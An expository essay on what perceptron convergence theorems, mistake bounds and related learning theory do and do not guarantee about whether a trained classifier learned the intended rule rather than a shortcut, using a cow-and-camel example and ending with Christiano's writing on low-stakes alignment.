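# What convergence and mistake-bound guarantees say about the rule a trained model has learned

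## Two rules that fit the same data

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives inputs with their correct answers and produces a rule for answering new inputs. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that proves things about such algorithms, for instance that one stops making errors on its training data after finitely many corrections, or that another approaches one particular rule among the many that fit. People who build AI systems usually also want to know whether the rule a system learned is the one they had in mind. A task with two animals shows how these questions differ.

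*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and most of the camels stand on sand. The network reduces its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. The beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports tests of a commercial image tagger on real photographs. The tagger gave "cow" 0.99 confidence on an alpine pasture but did not include it in its top five labels for cows by the sea.

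An *example* is one input, here a photograph, and its *label* is the right answer for it. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the algorithm can output. The *version space* is the part of that class that agrees with every labelled example so far. Now reduce each photograph to two properties, shape and background, with two values each. That leaves four kinds of picture and 2⁴ = 16 conceivable rules. If the training set holds only cows on grass and camels on sand, four of the sixteen rules fit it:

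| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Go by background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only if shape and background both match a cow | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| "Cow" if either matches | cow | camel | cow | cow |

Nothing in the training data favours the top row. One labelled cow on sand would rule out the two middle rows but leave the other two. How much one picture rules out depends on the hypothesis class, though. Let *s* and *b* equal +1 when shape and background match a cow and −1 when they match a camel, and suppose the algorithm can only output weighted votes, answering "cow" when *w*ₛ*s* + *w*ᵦ*b* is positive. Fitting the original data then requires only that *w*ₛ + *w*ᵦ > 0. Fitting the cow on sand also requires *w*ₛ > *w*ᵦ, so the rule must answer "camel" for a camel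 on grass, even though the training data include no such picture.

The *intended rule* is the function the designers want on all inputs, which here is to classify by shape. Shape is therefore the *core feature*. Background is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in training, but that correlation can change later. The cow on sand is a *conflicting example* because its spurious feature points to the wrong label. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of the training data and later data, such as cows appearing more often on beaches. A *shortcut* is a rule other than the intended one that fits all or almost all of the training data but fails after such a shift.

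Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, define core and spurious features exactly. They consider all the distributions the classifier might face and find the rule whose worst error over them is smallest. The features this rule uses are core (their word is "invariant"), and all others are spurious. The division therefore depends on which shifts one considers. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still find no unified definition of shortcut features. Some researchers identify them by failure after a shift, some by the lack of a causal link to the label, and some by sensitivity to adversarial changes in the input. Their own definition oddly implies that every classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut feature, so "shortcut"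 comes to mean nearly the same thing as "error".

### Labels and workings

"The concept the model acquired" can mean the labels the model would give on all inputs, including new ones, or the features it uses to compute those labels. Interpretability researchers mostly study the features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, describes a "concept-based" approach in which researchers propose concepts a network might use and then search for components that correspond to them.

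A model can give the same labels as the intended rule while computing them differently. Suppose it scores each picture as 2*s* + *b*, where *s* is shape and *b* is background. Background enters every computation, but shape has twice the weight, so the labels match the intended rule on all four kinds of picture. The model therefore has the concept if we judge by its labels, but only partly if we judge by how it computes them. Even the labels stop matching if shape is a matter of degree. A half-hidden cow with *s* = 0.3, standing on sand (*b* = −1), scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the model answers "camel". The labels matched on "all inputs" only when that meant the four clean pictures. It is often unhelpful, then, to ask whether a model uses the shape or the background, because it may use both, and the ratio of their weights decides which pictures it gets wrong.

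Conversely, networks with identical outputs can work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare two small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour and draw the same picture of a skull. The picture covers every input the network can receive, so the outputs agree everywhere. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of data. The evolved network had fairly orderly parts, while the one trained by gradient descent had a tangle of redundant pieces. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained thirty recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. All thirty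 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also construct a pair of networks with the same input–output behaviour at a given delay, and prove that no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them.

Networks that appear to have learned different algorithms may have learned the same one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition (sums like 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock) learn qualitatively different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons, rather than single neurons and weights as earlier work had, and concluded that the networks implement the same algorithm.

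Convergence theorems and mistake bounds count errors, and an error is a wrong label. A model that gives the intended label on every input therefore makes no errors, however it computes those labels. Its internal workings still matter as evidence. Nobody can check a classifier on every possible photograph, and examining how it works may help predict its labels on the unchecked ones.

### When the background helps, and when it is redundant

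The literature often puts two quite different situations under the name of shortcut learning.

Suppose fog blurs the photographs, so that shape identifies the animal correctly only 80% of the time, while the background matches the animal 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18 to 0.08, in favour of the background. The best possible rule on the training distribution therefore follows the background and is right 90% of the time. If the herds then trade places and the background matches only 10% of the time, this rule is right 10% of the time, while a rule based on shape is still right 80% of the time. This can happen even when training works correctly, because the background carried information that the blurred shape lacked, and a learner that maximises training accuracy has to use it.

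Arjovsky and colleagues give a version with continuous variables. An outcome Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise of variance 10, and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Least-squares regression of Y on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/11 and X₂ a weight of 10/11. Its mean squared error is about 0.9, compared with 10 for the rule "Y equals X₁". If someone then fixes X₂ at a million, the regression predicts that Y is around 900,000, while the rule "Y equals X₁" still has a mean squared error of 10.

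In clear weather, shape alone determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that when the core feature determines the label, the background adds no information about it. The best predictor on the training distribution then needs only the core feature, and it remains the best when the relation between background and label changes. Models trained in the ordinary way still rely on the background. In one of the paper's simulations, a linear model fitted every training example but got fewer than 40% of the shifted examples right. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly object that earlier theory could explain reliance on the background when the core feature is noisy, but explained much less when a simple rule on the core feature is always right. In that case, the preference for the background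 has to come from the training procedure or from chance patterns in a finite sample.

Puli and colleagues' argument does require conflicting examples to have a nonzero probability in training. If the training distribution contains no cows on sand, it doesn't determine the right label for such a picture, and classifying by background works exactly as well in training as classifying by shape.

Definitions of a spurious feature can hide the difference between these cases. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require that the feature carry information about the target in training that the core feature lacks, so the grass in a clear photograph is not spurious. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) requires only that the pattern predict the label in training and be irrelevant to the target function,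 so the grass counts as spurious. The difference between foggy and clear photographs matters in practice. In fog, a learner that optimises better on the same distribution will rely more on the background, and ignoring the background lowers training accuracy. In clear weather, ignoring it does not lower training accuracy, and a different training procedure might be enough to stop the learner relying on it.

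### The argument under test

Somebody with a convergence theorem in hand might reason as follows.

1. The intended rule fits the training data.
2. Training provably ends in a rule that fits the training data.
3. So the model has the intended rule.
4. So the model will be right after a distribution shift.

In fog, the argument fails at step 1 because the intended rule gets a fifth of the training pictures wrong. The theorems establish step 2 under certain conditions, and step 4 follows from step 3 if the right labels stay the same. But step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Those steps place both the intended rule and the learned rule in the version space, which guarantees that they are identical only if the version space contains a single rule. The one in the table above contains four. A somewhat weaker condition would also suffice, namely that all rules in the version space agree on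 every input the model will receive after the shift.

With *n* yes-or-no properties, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. If the hypothesis class includes all of these rules, each new labelled input halves the number that remain, so a single rule is left only when every input has a label. By then there are no unseen inputs left to generalise to. Labelled examples can therefore single out one rule earlier only if the hypothesis class is small, and large networks do not provide a small class. Li and colleagues recall the finding that large convolutional networks can fit random labels without error. If a network can fit any labels on a set of images, then the correct labels for half of the set leave every labelling of the other half in the version space.

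A model can pass a test on examples held back from training without having learned the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why by arranging rules in nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also do well on fresh examples from the same distribution, and of those only the intended rule also works on data of a different kind. In the paper's toy task, a network has to tell stars from moons. The training images always show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons, which are smaller, in the other two corners. Rules based on location, shape or the number of white pixels all pass a test on held-back images. A fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned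 this rule because its design excludes it. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this worry earlier in *Magical Categories* (2008), a blog post on the risks of advanced AI. He criticises Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more powerful systems as their values. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. Two concepts can both fit this set but disagree about whether a microscopic smiley face made of molecules, which the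 system meets later, counts as a smile. Hibbard had objected that a superintelligence would hardly miss a distinction that is trivial for people. Yudkowsky replies that telling two things apart is easy, but how each should be classified depends on what the labellers wanted, and their labels never covered this case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a related point about induction in general with his invented colour word "grue".

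The post also retells the parable of a network that learned to separate cloudy days from sunny ones when the army wanted it to find tanks, a story that Yudkowsky says "might or might not be fact". The counting argument doesn't depend on this story. It shows only that the data leave the choice of rule open, and training may still choose the intended one. As Yudkowsky writes, the choice is a matter of inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to the data. He adds that there is "no statistical guarantee" once the training problems and the real ones come from different processes. This is fair for theorems about random samples, but some theorems about learners that keep receiving corrections assume no distribution. Step 3 might therefore be repaired by labels that continue after deployment, more random data, an optimiser that happens to favour the intended rule, assumptions about how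 the world can change, or better-chosen data.

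## The perceptron convergence theorem

Step 2 of that argument, that training ends in a rule that fits the training data, has a short proof for a very simple learner, the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958) presented it in *The Perceptron* as a model of how a brain might store what it learns. Sensory units respond to points of an image. Each association unit receives signals from some of these units and switches on if their sum reaches a threshold. Response units then add up the signals from the association units and produce the answer.

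In the 1958 version, association units gained strength by being active. The convergence theorem concerns a different learning rule, error correction, which Rosenblatt (1962) defines in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. This rule changes connections only after a wrong answer, when it shifts those from the active association units to the response unit in the direction that reduces the error. The connections further back never change, so the machine's builder fixes its features in advance, and training only determines how much each feature counts.

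In today's notation, *x* is the list of an example's feature values, *y* is its label (+1 or −1), and *w* is the list of weights. The dot product *w*·*x* multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The perceptron predicts the sign of *w*·*x*, so the example's score, *y*(*w*·*x*), is positive when the prediction is correct. If the score is zero or negative, the perceptron replaces *w* with *w* + *yx*, which raises that example's score by |*x*|², the squared length of *x*. Otherwise it leaves *w* unchanged. A score of zero counts as a mistake, so a perceptron that starts from *w* = 0 always makes a mistake on its first example.

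### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that no input is longer than *R*, and that some vector *u* of length 1 satisfies *y*(*u*·*x*) ≥ γ for every example, where γ is positive. Then *u* is a *separator*, a linear rule that classifies all the data correctly, and its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, is at least γ. The theorem is that a perceptron starting from *w* = 0 makes at most *R*²/γ² mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the examples.

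The result is usually credited to Novikoff and dated to 1962, when he gave a talk on it. His *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963) already calls it one of the most often re-proved results in the field. The report proves that the perceptron makes only a finite number of corrections from any starting weights. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* derives the explicit bound *R*²/γ², which follows from the same pair of inequalities.

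Let *w*ₖ be the weights after the *k*th mistake, which happened on the example (*x*, *y*), so that *w*ₖ = *w*ₖ₋₁ + *yx*.

1. Taking the dot product with *u* gives *w*ₖ·*u* = *w*ₖ₋₁·*u* + *y*(*x*·*u*). The last term is at least γ, so every mistake adds at least γ, and *w*ₖ·*u* ≥ *k*γ.
2. Squaring the length gives |*w*ₖ|² = |*w*ₖ₋₁|² + 2*y*(*w*ₖ₋₁·*x*) + |*x*|². The middle term is zero or negative because the perceptron got this example wrong, and the last is at most *R*². So |*w*ₖ|² ≤ *kR*².
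3. Since *u* has length 1, *w*ₖ·*u* cannot exceed |*w*ₖ|. Therefore *k*γ ≤ √*k*·*R*, and *k* ≤ *R*²/γ².

Each correction makes an angle of at least 90° with the current weight vector *w*, so the length of *w* grows no faster than √*k*. Its component along *u* grows at least in proportion to *k*. Since the component can't exceed the length, the number of corrections is limited. Novikoff compares the situation to a point that always moves at right angles to its own position and so stays on a sphere.

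The proof assumes no probability distribution, and the number of features doesn't appear in the bound. Novikoff also requires every example to keep coming back, because otherwise the corrections could stop while the final weights still misclassify some of the data.

### What *u* is for

The proof requires that a separating vector *u* exist, but the perceptron never receives it. Any separator can serve as *u*, and if there is one, there are infinitely many. The perceptron ends at one of them, but Oregon State University's *Perceptron Convergence Theorem and Proof* (2023) notes that it is "not necessarily the same oracle vector that you have in your mind".

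The intended rule can serve as *u* if it separates the data. The theorem then limits the number of mistakes to *R*²/γ², where γ is the intended rule's own margin. The proof also guarantees some progress towards the intended rule, since its first two steps together show that the cosine of the angle between *w* and *u* is at least √*k*·γ/*R* after *k* mistakes. This guarantee gets stronger as mistakes accumulate, so a short training run gives a weaker guarantee than a long one. A perceptron that made every mistake the bound allows would have to point exactly along *u*, but one that stops early can end up far from it.

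A perceptron that fits its training data may still have no answer for other inputs. To prove that some perceptron can represent every possible classification, Rosenblatt constructs one with a separate association unit for each possible image. Suppose this machine trains on one image of a cow on grass and one of a camel on sand. It makes one mistake on each, reaching the bound of two, and then classifies both correctly. An image of a cow on sand activates a third unit, whose weight is still zero, so the score is zero and the machine gives no definite answer. Rosenblatt's version of the theorem covers a fixed set of stimuli, each of which keeps recurring, and he lists a "lack of ability to generalize their performance to new stimuli" among the main deficiencies of these perceptrons.

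In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) call it "vacuous" to cite the theorem as assurance that learning will eventually find a correct setting, because a real machine has finitely many settings and could try them all. Their complaint was mainly about speed, and they report tasks on which the convergence time grows even faster than exponentially with the size of the image. The bound *R*²/γ² partly answers this by limiting the number of mistakes, but it is enormous when the margin is tiny. Their comparison with exhaustive search also applies to the choice of rule. If someone tried settings one by one and stopped at the first that fit, nobody would take the fit as evidence that this setting was the intended one. The convergence theorem provides no more evidence of that than exhaustive search does.

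The theorem also requires that a separator exist. The foggy photographs of the previous section may have none, and a perceptron that keeps cycling through data without a separator never stops making mistakes. For this case, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a bound of (*R*/ρ + √*L*)² on the number of mistakes, for every vector *u* of length at most 1 and every positive ρ. Here *L* adds up how far *u* falls short of the margin ρ, as a fraction of ρ, on the examples that triggered corrections. The *u* that makes the expression smallest gives the best bound, and for the foggy photographs it may well be a rule that follows the background.

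### A shortcut learned from one example

In the clear-weather case, let *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature, shape, has the value *y*. The spurious feature, background, has the value 3*y*, so it is as reliable as shape but three times as large. Every training input is then (1, 3) or (−1, −3), and a weight vector (*w*₁, *w*₂) fits the data whenever *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ > 0. The intended rule (1, 0) satisfies this condition, as do the pure shortcut (0, 1) and even (−2, 1), which counts a cow's shape as evidence for a camel.

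The perceptron starts from *w* = 0. The first example, whichever animal it shows, scores zero and causes an update to *w* = (1, 3). Every training example now scores 1 + 9 = 10, so the perceptron makes no further updates. Each input has squared length 10, and the separator in the direction (1, 3) has a margin of √10. The mistake bound *R*²/γ² is therefore 1, which is exactly the number of mistakes the perceptron makes.

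Now freeze the model, so that it no longer updates, and let the herds trade places. The inputs become (*y*, −3*y*), and each of them scores 1 − 9 = −8. The frozen model gets every picture wrong. (A perceptron that still received labels would start to correct itself.)

The choice of *u* makes a large difference to the bound on these data:

| Separator used as *u* | Margin | *R*²/γ² | Its own answers after the herds trade places |
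|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | all right |
| Background only, (0, 1) | 3 | 1.1 | all wrong |
| Both, in the direction (1, 3) | 3.2 | 1 | all wrong |

If *u* is the intended rule, the theorem allows ten mistakes. The limit falls to one only for separators that rely on the background. The guarantee about angles is correspondingly weak. After one mistake, the cosine between *w* and the intended rule must be at least 1/√10. For the learned weights it is exactly 1/√10, which is an angle of about 72 degrees.

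In this example, the background does not make the task any easier. Without it, *R* and γ are both 1, the bound is again one mistake, and the perceptron learns the intended rule in one step. The background does speed up learning if shape is harder to use. Suppose a shape measurement is 2 for every cow and 1 for every camel, and a constant feature equal to 1 lets the perceptron set a threshold. The intended rule is to answer "cow" when the measurement exceeds some value between 1 and 2. Trained on alternating cows and camels, with only the constant and the shape as inputs, the perceptron makes 13 mistakes, against a bound of 65, before it reaches the weights (−3, 2), which put the threshold at 1.5.

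If the same learner also gets the background as a third feature, again with the value 3*y*, it makes only one mistake, and the bound drops from 65 to about 1.5. But when the herds trade places, it misclassifies every picture, whereas the slower learner trained without the background still gets them all right. The background enlarged the margin, which tightened the bound, and training finished sooner because the perceptron had learned a shortcut, so fast convergence is not evidence that a model has learned the intended rule.

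### Order and starting point

As Novikoff notes, the perceptron's corrections are cumulative. If its weights start at zero, they end as a sum of the examples it got wrong, each counted once per mistake. The order of the examples affects which ones it gets wrong, and so which separator it learns.

The three-feature learner's final weights depend on which picture it sees first. If that picture is a cow, it stops at the weights (1, 2, 3) for constant, shape and background. If it is a camel, the learner stops at (−1, −1, 3), with a negative weight on shape. Either way, it fits the training data after one mistake. But on pictures with a blank background (a value of 0), the cow-first learner calls every animal a cow and the camel-first learner calls every animal a camel. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois advise processing examples in random order, because datasets often contain long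 runs of similar items. This is sensible, but it means that chance determines which of these two separators the learner reaches.

The starting weights also affect which rule the perceptron learns. In the two-feature example, a perceptron that starts at (1, 0) keeps the intended rule, and one that starts at (0, 1) keeps the shortcut. Neither makes any mistakes, so their training records are identical. Gradient descent on certain losses leads more predictably to particular separators, but the perceptron theorem does not determine which separator the perceptron will reach.

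### Rescaling the features

The outcome depends on the scale of the background feature, so a reader might object that sensible preprocessing would remove the factor of 3. Suppose the background has the value *sy*, where *s* is positive. The perceptron stops at *w* = (1, *s*) after one mistake, and once the herds trade places every picture scores 1 − *s*². With *s* = 3 this is −8. Dividing the background feature by ten gives *s* = 0.3 and a score of 0.91, so the frozen model gets every shifted picture right.

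However, that division requires knowing which feature to divide. A rule such as "shrink whichever feature has the larger numbers" gives the right result here, but it would do harm if the shape measurements were larger, and their size may depend only on whether they are in metres or centimetres. The usual neutral procedure is to standardise, which means recentring and rescaling each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If cows and camels are equally common, shape and background both become *y*. The perceptron then learns *w* = (1, 1), and every shifted picture scores exactly zero. Novikoff describes such a perceptron as having "refrained from commitment".

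After standardising, the two columns of training data are identical, so no calculation on them can reveal which one is shape, and any procedure that treats identical columns alike must give them the same scale. The tie also depends on there being only one background feature. Suppose the camera records two, the colour of the ground and the colour of the vegetation, and both change when the herds move. The standardised inputs are then (*y*, *y*, *y*), the learned weights are (1, 1, 1), and the shifted pictures score 1 − 2 = −1. Merging the two background features into one would again require knowing what the columns mean, since all three are identical in the training data.

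Designers often have this knowledge and can reasonably use it. Minsky and Papert thought that learning at a useful rate "presupposes some significant prior structure", and that perceptrons could work well when somebody had matched the features to the task. But the bound *R*²/γ² equals 1 for every value of *s*, including the scale at which the frozen model gets every shifted picture right and the scale at which it gets every one wrong. A good outcome therefore comes from the designer's choice of *s*.

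## Mistake bounds when the data can change

The perceptron that had learned to classify pictures by background got every one wrong after the herds traded places, but only because it had stopped updating. Online learning theory studies learners that keep receiving labels and updating. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) set out its standard model, in which learning is a series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an input, predicts one of two labels, and then receives feedback on whether the prediction was correct. There is no separate training phase, so every error counts from the first trial.

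Littlestone assumes that a single rule, the target, determines the right answer in every trial, and that the target belongs to a hypothesis class the learner knows. He assumes nothing about the inputs, which an adversary may choose and order freely. A *mistake bound* is an upper limit on the learner's errors that holds for every target in the class and every sequence of inputs, however long.

### Halving

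For a finite class *H*, the halving algorithm predicts whatever the majority of the rules in the version space predict. When it makes a mistake, at least half of those rules made the same mistake, and the algorithm removes them. The target is never wrong, so it is never removed. Since the version space starts with |*H*| rules, always keeps at least one, and shrinks by at least half with each mistake, the algorithm makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes.

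For the sixteen possible rules on shape and background, the limit is four mistakes. A learner that memorised each answer would do as well, since there are only four kinds of picture. The weighted votes on shape and background can produce only four different sets of answers (by shape, by background, and the reverse of each), so halving makes at most two mistakes. It might make one on the first picture and another on the first conflicting example.

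The bound of log₂|*H*| mistakes can be far higher than the number the halving algorithm can actually make. Littlestone considers a class with one rule for each possible input, where each rule answers "yes" to its own input and "no" to all others. With *n* binary features there are 2ⁿ such rules, so the bound is *n*. Halving makes at most one mistake, because the majority of rules always answer "no" and the first mistake reveals the target.

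### The exact number, and a class that has none

Littlestone finds the best possible bound by drawing the adversary's options as a tree. Each branching point has an input, and its two branches represent the two possible labels. Every path from top to bottom must agree with at least one rule in the class. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind.

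If such a tree has depth *d*, an adversary can force *d* mistakes on any deterministic learner. It starts with the input at the top, declares each prediction wrong, and moves down the branch for the other label. Some rule in the class still agrees with all the labels the adversary gave. If no such tree is deeper, a learner can limit itself to *d* mistakes by predicting the label whose remaining rules allow the deeper tree. The two labels can't both leave trees of depth *d*, because joining those trees under the new input would give a tree of depth *d* + 1. So each mistake reduces the depth by at least one.

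For threshold rules, the number of mistakes an adversary can force depends on how many times it can split the range of possible thresholds. Suppose a shape measurement has whole-number readings from 0 to 1,024, and there are 1,024 rules, one for each threshold from 1 to 1,024. Each rule answers "cow" at or above its threshold and "camel" below it. The adversary starts with a reading of 512, which splits the rules evenly, and after each mistake it picks the middle of the remaining range. This forces ten mistakes, and the halving algorithm never makes more. If readings and thresholds can be any real number, the adversary can keep splitting the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite and no learner has a finite mistake bound.

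Yet thresholds are about as simple as a class can be by the usual measure for random data, the *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single reading either label, but no threshold can label the lower of two readings a cow and the higher a camel, so the VC dimension is 1.

The perceptron's finite bound is consistent with this, even though linear rules include thresholds, because the bound depends on the margin γ. As an adversary's readings close in on the threshold, γ shrinks towards zero and *R*²/γ² grows without limit. Kakade's lecture notes, *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, use a margin to replace the infinite class of linear rules with a finite grid of weight vectors, to which halving applies.

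Real data may fall between random draws and an adversary's choices. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, study a learner that can sample from a simulator of the process that produces its inputs. If the simulator is exact and the target is in the class, the expected number of errors over *T* trials grows only like log *T* for a class of fixed VC dimension, even when inputs depend on each other in complicated ways, so thresholds become learnable again. The bound gets worse as the simulator departs from the real process. If the herds never trade places in the simulator, the bound does not limit the errors made when they do so in reality.

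### Many irrelevant features

Mistake bounds also show how well learners do when only a few features matter. Suppose an input lists *N* features, each present or absent, and the correct answer is "cow" when at least one of *k* particular features is present. Littlestone's algorithm for this problem, Winnow, starts with a weight of 1 on every feature and answers "cow" when the weights of the features present add up to more than *N*/2. If it misses a cow, it doubles the weights of the features present. If it wrongly answers "cow", it sets the weights of the features present to zero.

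The proof counts doublings and zeroings separately.

1. Winnow doubles weights only when it misses a cow, so at least one of the *k* relevant features is present and its weight doubles. It never zeroes a relevant weight, because it zeroes only when none of these features is present.
2. A weight can double only while it is at most *N*/2, so no weight exceeds *N*. Each relevant weight therefore doubles at most log₂*N* times, which allows at most *k* log₂*N* doubling steps.
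3. All the weights together start at *N*. A doubling step adds at most *N*/2 to this total, and a zeroing step removes at least *N*/2. The total can't become negative, so there are at most two more zeroing steps than doubling steps.

This gives at most 2*k* log₂*N* + 2 mistakes. With 1,024 features of which three matter, the limit is 62.

The convergence theorem bounds the perceptron's mistakes at order *kN*, about 13,000 in this case. Kivinen and Warmuth (1995), in *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow*, suspect that this is too high, but they also construct an adversary that forces a perceptron starting from zero weights to make *N* − *k* + 1 mistakes, or 1,022 here. The adversary's inputs are essentially at right angles to one another, and the perceptron's weights are a sum of past examples, so what it learned from those examples doesn't help with the next one. In their experiments on random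 data, the perceptron's mistakes also grew almost in proportion to *N*. It did better than Winnow when most features mattered and each input contained few of them.

In Winnow's bound, a spurious feature counts as one more irrelevant feature, even if it matched the label perfectly for years. A thousand extra spurious features would double *N* in the example and raise the limit from 62 mistakes to 68. Winnow can still learn a shortcut. If horns identify cows and grass accompanies horns in every picture, Winnow changes both weights together and they stay equal. If its weights are then frozen, it will make the same prediction for a horned animal on sand as for a hornless one on grass.

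### The perceptron after the herds trade places

Because mistake bounds assume no fixed distribution, they cover distribution shift. If the herds trade places after the thousandth picture, that is one more possible sequence, and the theorem holds for all of them. In the two-feature example, the move changes the inputs from (*y*, 3*y*) to (*y*, −3*y*), and this time the perceptron keeps updating:

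| Picture | Input × label | Score | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first one | (1, 3) | 0, a mistake | (1, 3) |
| All others before the move | (1, 3) | 10 | (1, 3) |
| The first after the move | (1, −3) | −8, a mistake | (2, 0) |
| All later ones, of either kind | (1, 3) or (1, −3) | 2 | (2, 0) |

One conflicting example reduces the weight on background to zero, and the learner makes no further mistakes, even if the herds later move back. It makes two mistakes in total. For the combined stream, *R*² is 10 and the largest possible margin is 1, which only the intended rule achieves, so the mistake bound is 10. The separator (1, 3), which had the largest margin on the original data, does not separate the combined stream.

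The correction is this clean because the new pictures mirror the old ones exactly. If the background changes to −2*y* instead, the first update gives (2, 1), which scores zero on the next shifted picture. The second update gives (3, −1), which is right on all the shifted pictures but scores zero on the original kind. The learner now relies on the background in the opposite way. It settles on (5, 0), after five mistakes in all, only if both kinds of picture keep coming.

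These results hold only if the true labels keep arriving, the model keeps updating, and the intended rule is in the class.

Christiano discusses the first two in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*. If people train a system for a month and then release a static version, he writes, no guarantee limits its errors, and it may repeat the same error indefinitely. Scarce feedback also weakens the guarantee. If a random 1% of decisions receive feedback, each mistake counted by the theorem corresponds to about a hundred bad decisions, and only the last leads to a correction. The labels must also follow the intended rule. If the labellers themselves rely on the background, a learner that agrees with them makes no mistakes by this count and is not corrected.

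If the intended rule isn't in the class, the bound doesn't apply. Suppose the right answer is "cow" only when both shape and background match a cow. No weighted vote on the two features is right on all four kinds of picture, since it always gives opposite answers for a cow on sand and a camel on grass, and neither should be labeled "cow". Halving would eliminate every rule, and the perceptron would keep making mistakes as long as both of these pictures kept appearing.

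### How many errors, but not when

A mistake bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. Littlestone makes this point with the example of a sequence that repeats one input any number of times before moving on to inputs the learner has not yet learned to answer correctly.

A learner can classify many pictures correctly and still have all its permitted mistakes left to make. All 1,024 threshold rules agree that a reading of 0 is a camel and a reading of 1,024 is a cow. If the halving algorithm sees a million pictures with only these two readings, it gets every one right but learns nothing, because no picture eliminates a rule. It can still make all ten mistakes the bound permits, and an adversary can force them one after another, starting with a reading of 512. The perceptron can likewise get a million ordinary pictures right and then misclassify the first cow on sand.

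In principle, a learner can make all its mistakes before deployment. Littlestone shows that if someone can inspect the learner's current rule and produce an input it gets wrong whenever one exists, a learner with a mistake bound of *M* identifies the target after at most *M* + 1 such checks. But this requires someone who can compare the learned rule with the intended one on every possible input, which nobody can do in most applications.

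### When errors are cheap

Timing matters much less if each error does little harm and somebody can correct it. A spam filter that makes at most ten mistakes is good whether it makes them this week or next year. Christiano prefers building systems that can withstand a few errors at the worst possible moments to the other responses he considers in the Arbital post. He thinks giving up supervised learning would be a severe handicap, and that nobody is close to understanding it well enough to control when the errors occur.

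Even in a small system, a few errors can do a lot of harm. Christiano gives the example of an AI that answers whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is odd or even. To check an answer, a person asks the same question about each half of the range, sees whether the answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats the process down to a single number, which they check by hand. If the AI is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answers can all be consistent even though the final answer is wrong. The check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so the AI gives about 8,000 wrong final answers, on average, before anyone corrects the error.

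Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* sets a precise goal for situations where individual errors do little harm. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves as intended from then on, and let *D* be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is that after *T* decisions, the total utility falls short of a well-behaved system's by at most a constant times ρ*D*√*T*. If the constant and *D* are both 1, the shortfall after a million decisions is at most 1,000ρ, or an average of a thousandth of ρ per decision. After a hundred million decisions, the average is at most a ten-thousandth of ρ.

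Christiano argues that the total shortfall is the sum of what each decision loses compared with the decision the well-behaved system would have made. Learning theorists call this sum *regret*. Stochastic gradient descent provably keeps regret to the order of √*T* when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and his case that networks behave similarly is informal and rests partly on the experiments he knows of. He also assumes that someone can compute each decision's utility exactly, though he acknowledges that nobody can. He aims to show that, when stakes are low, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective, because retraining handles distribution shift.

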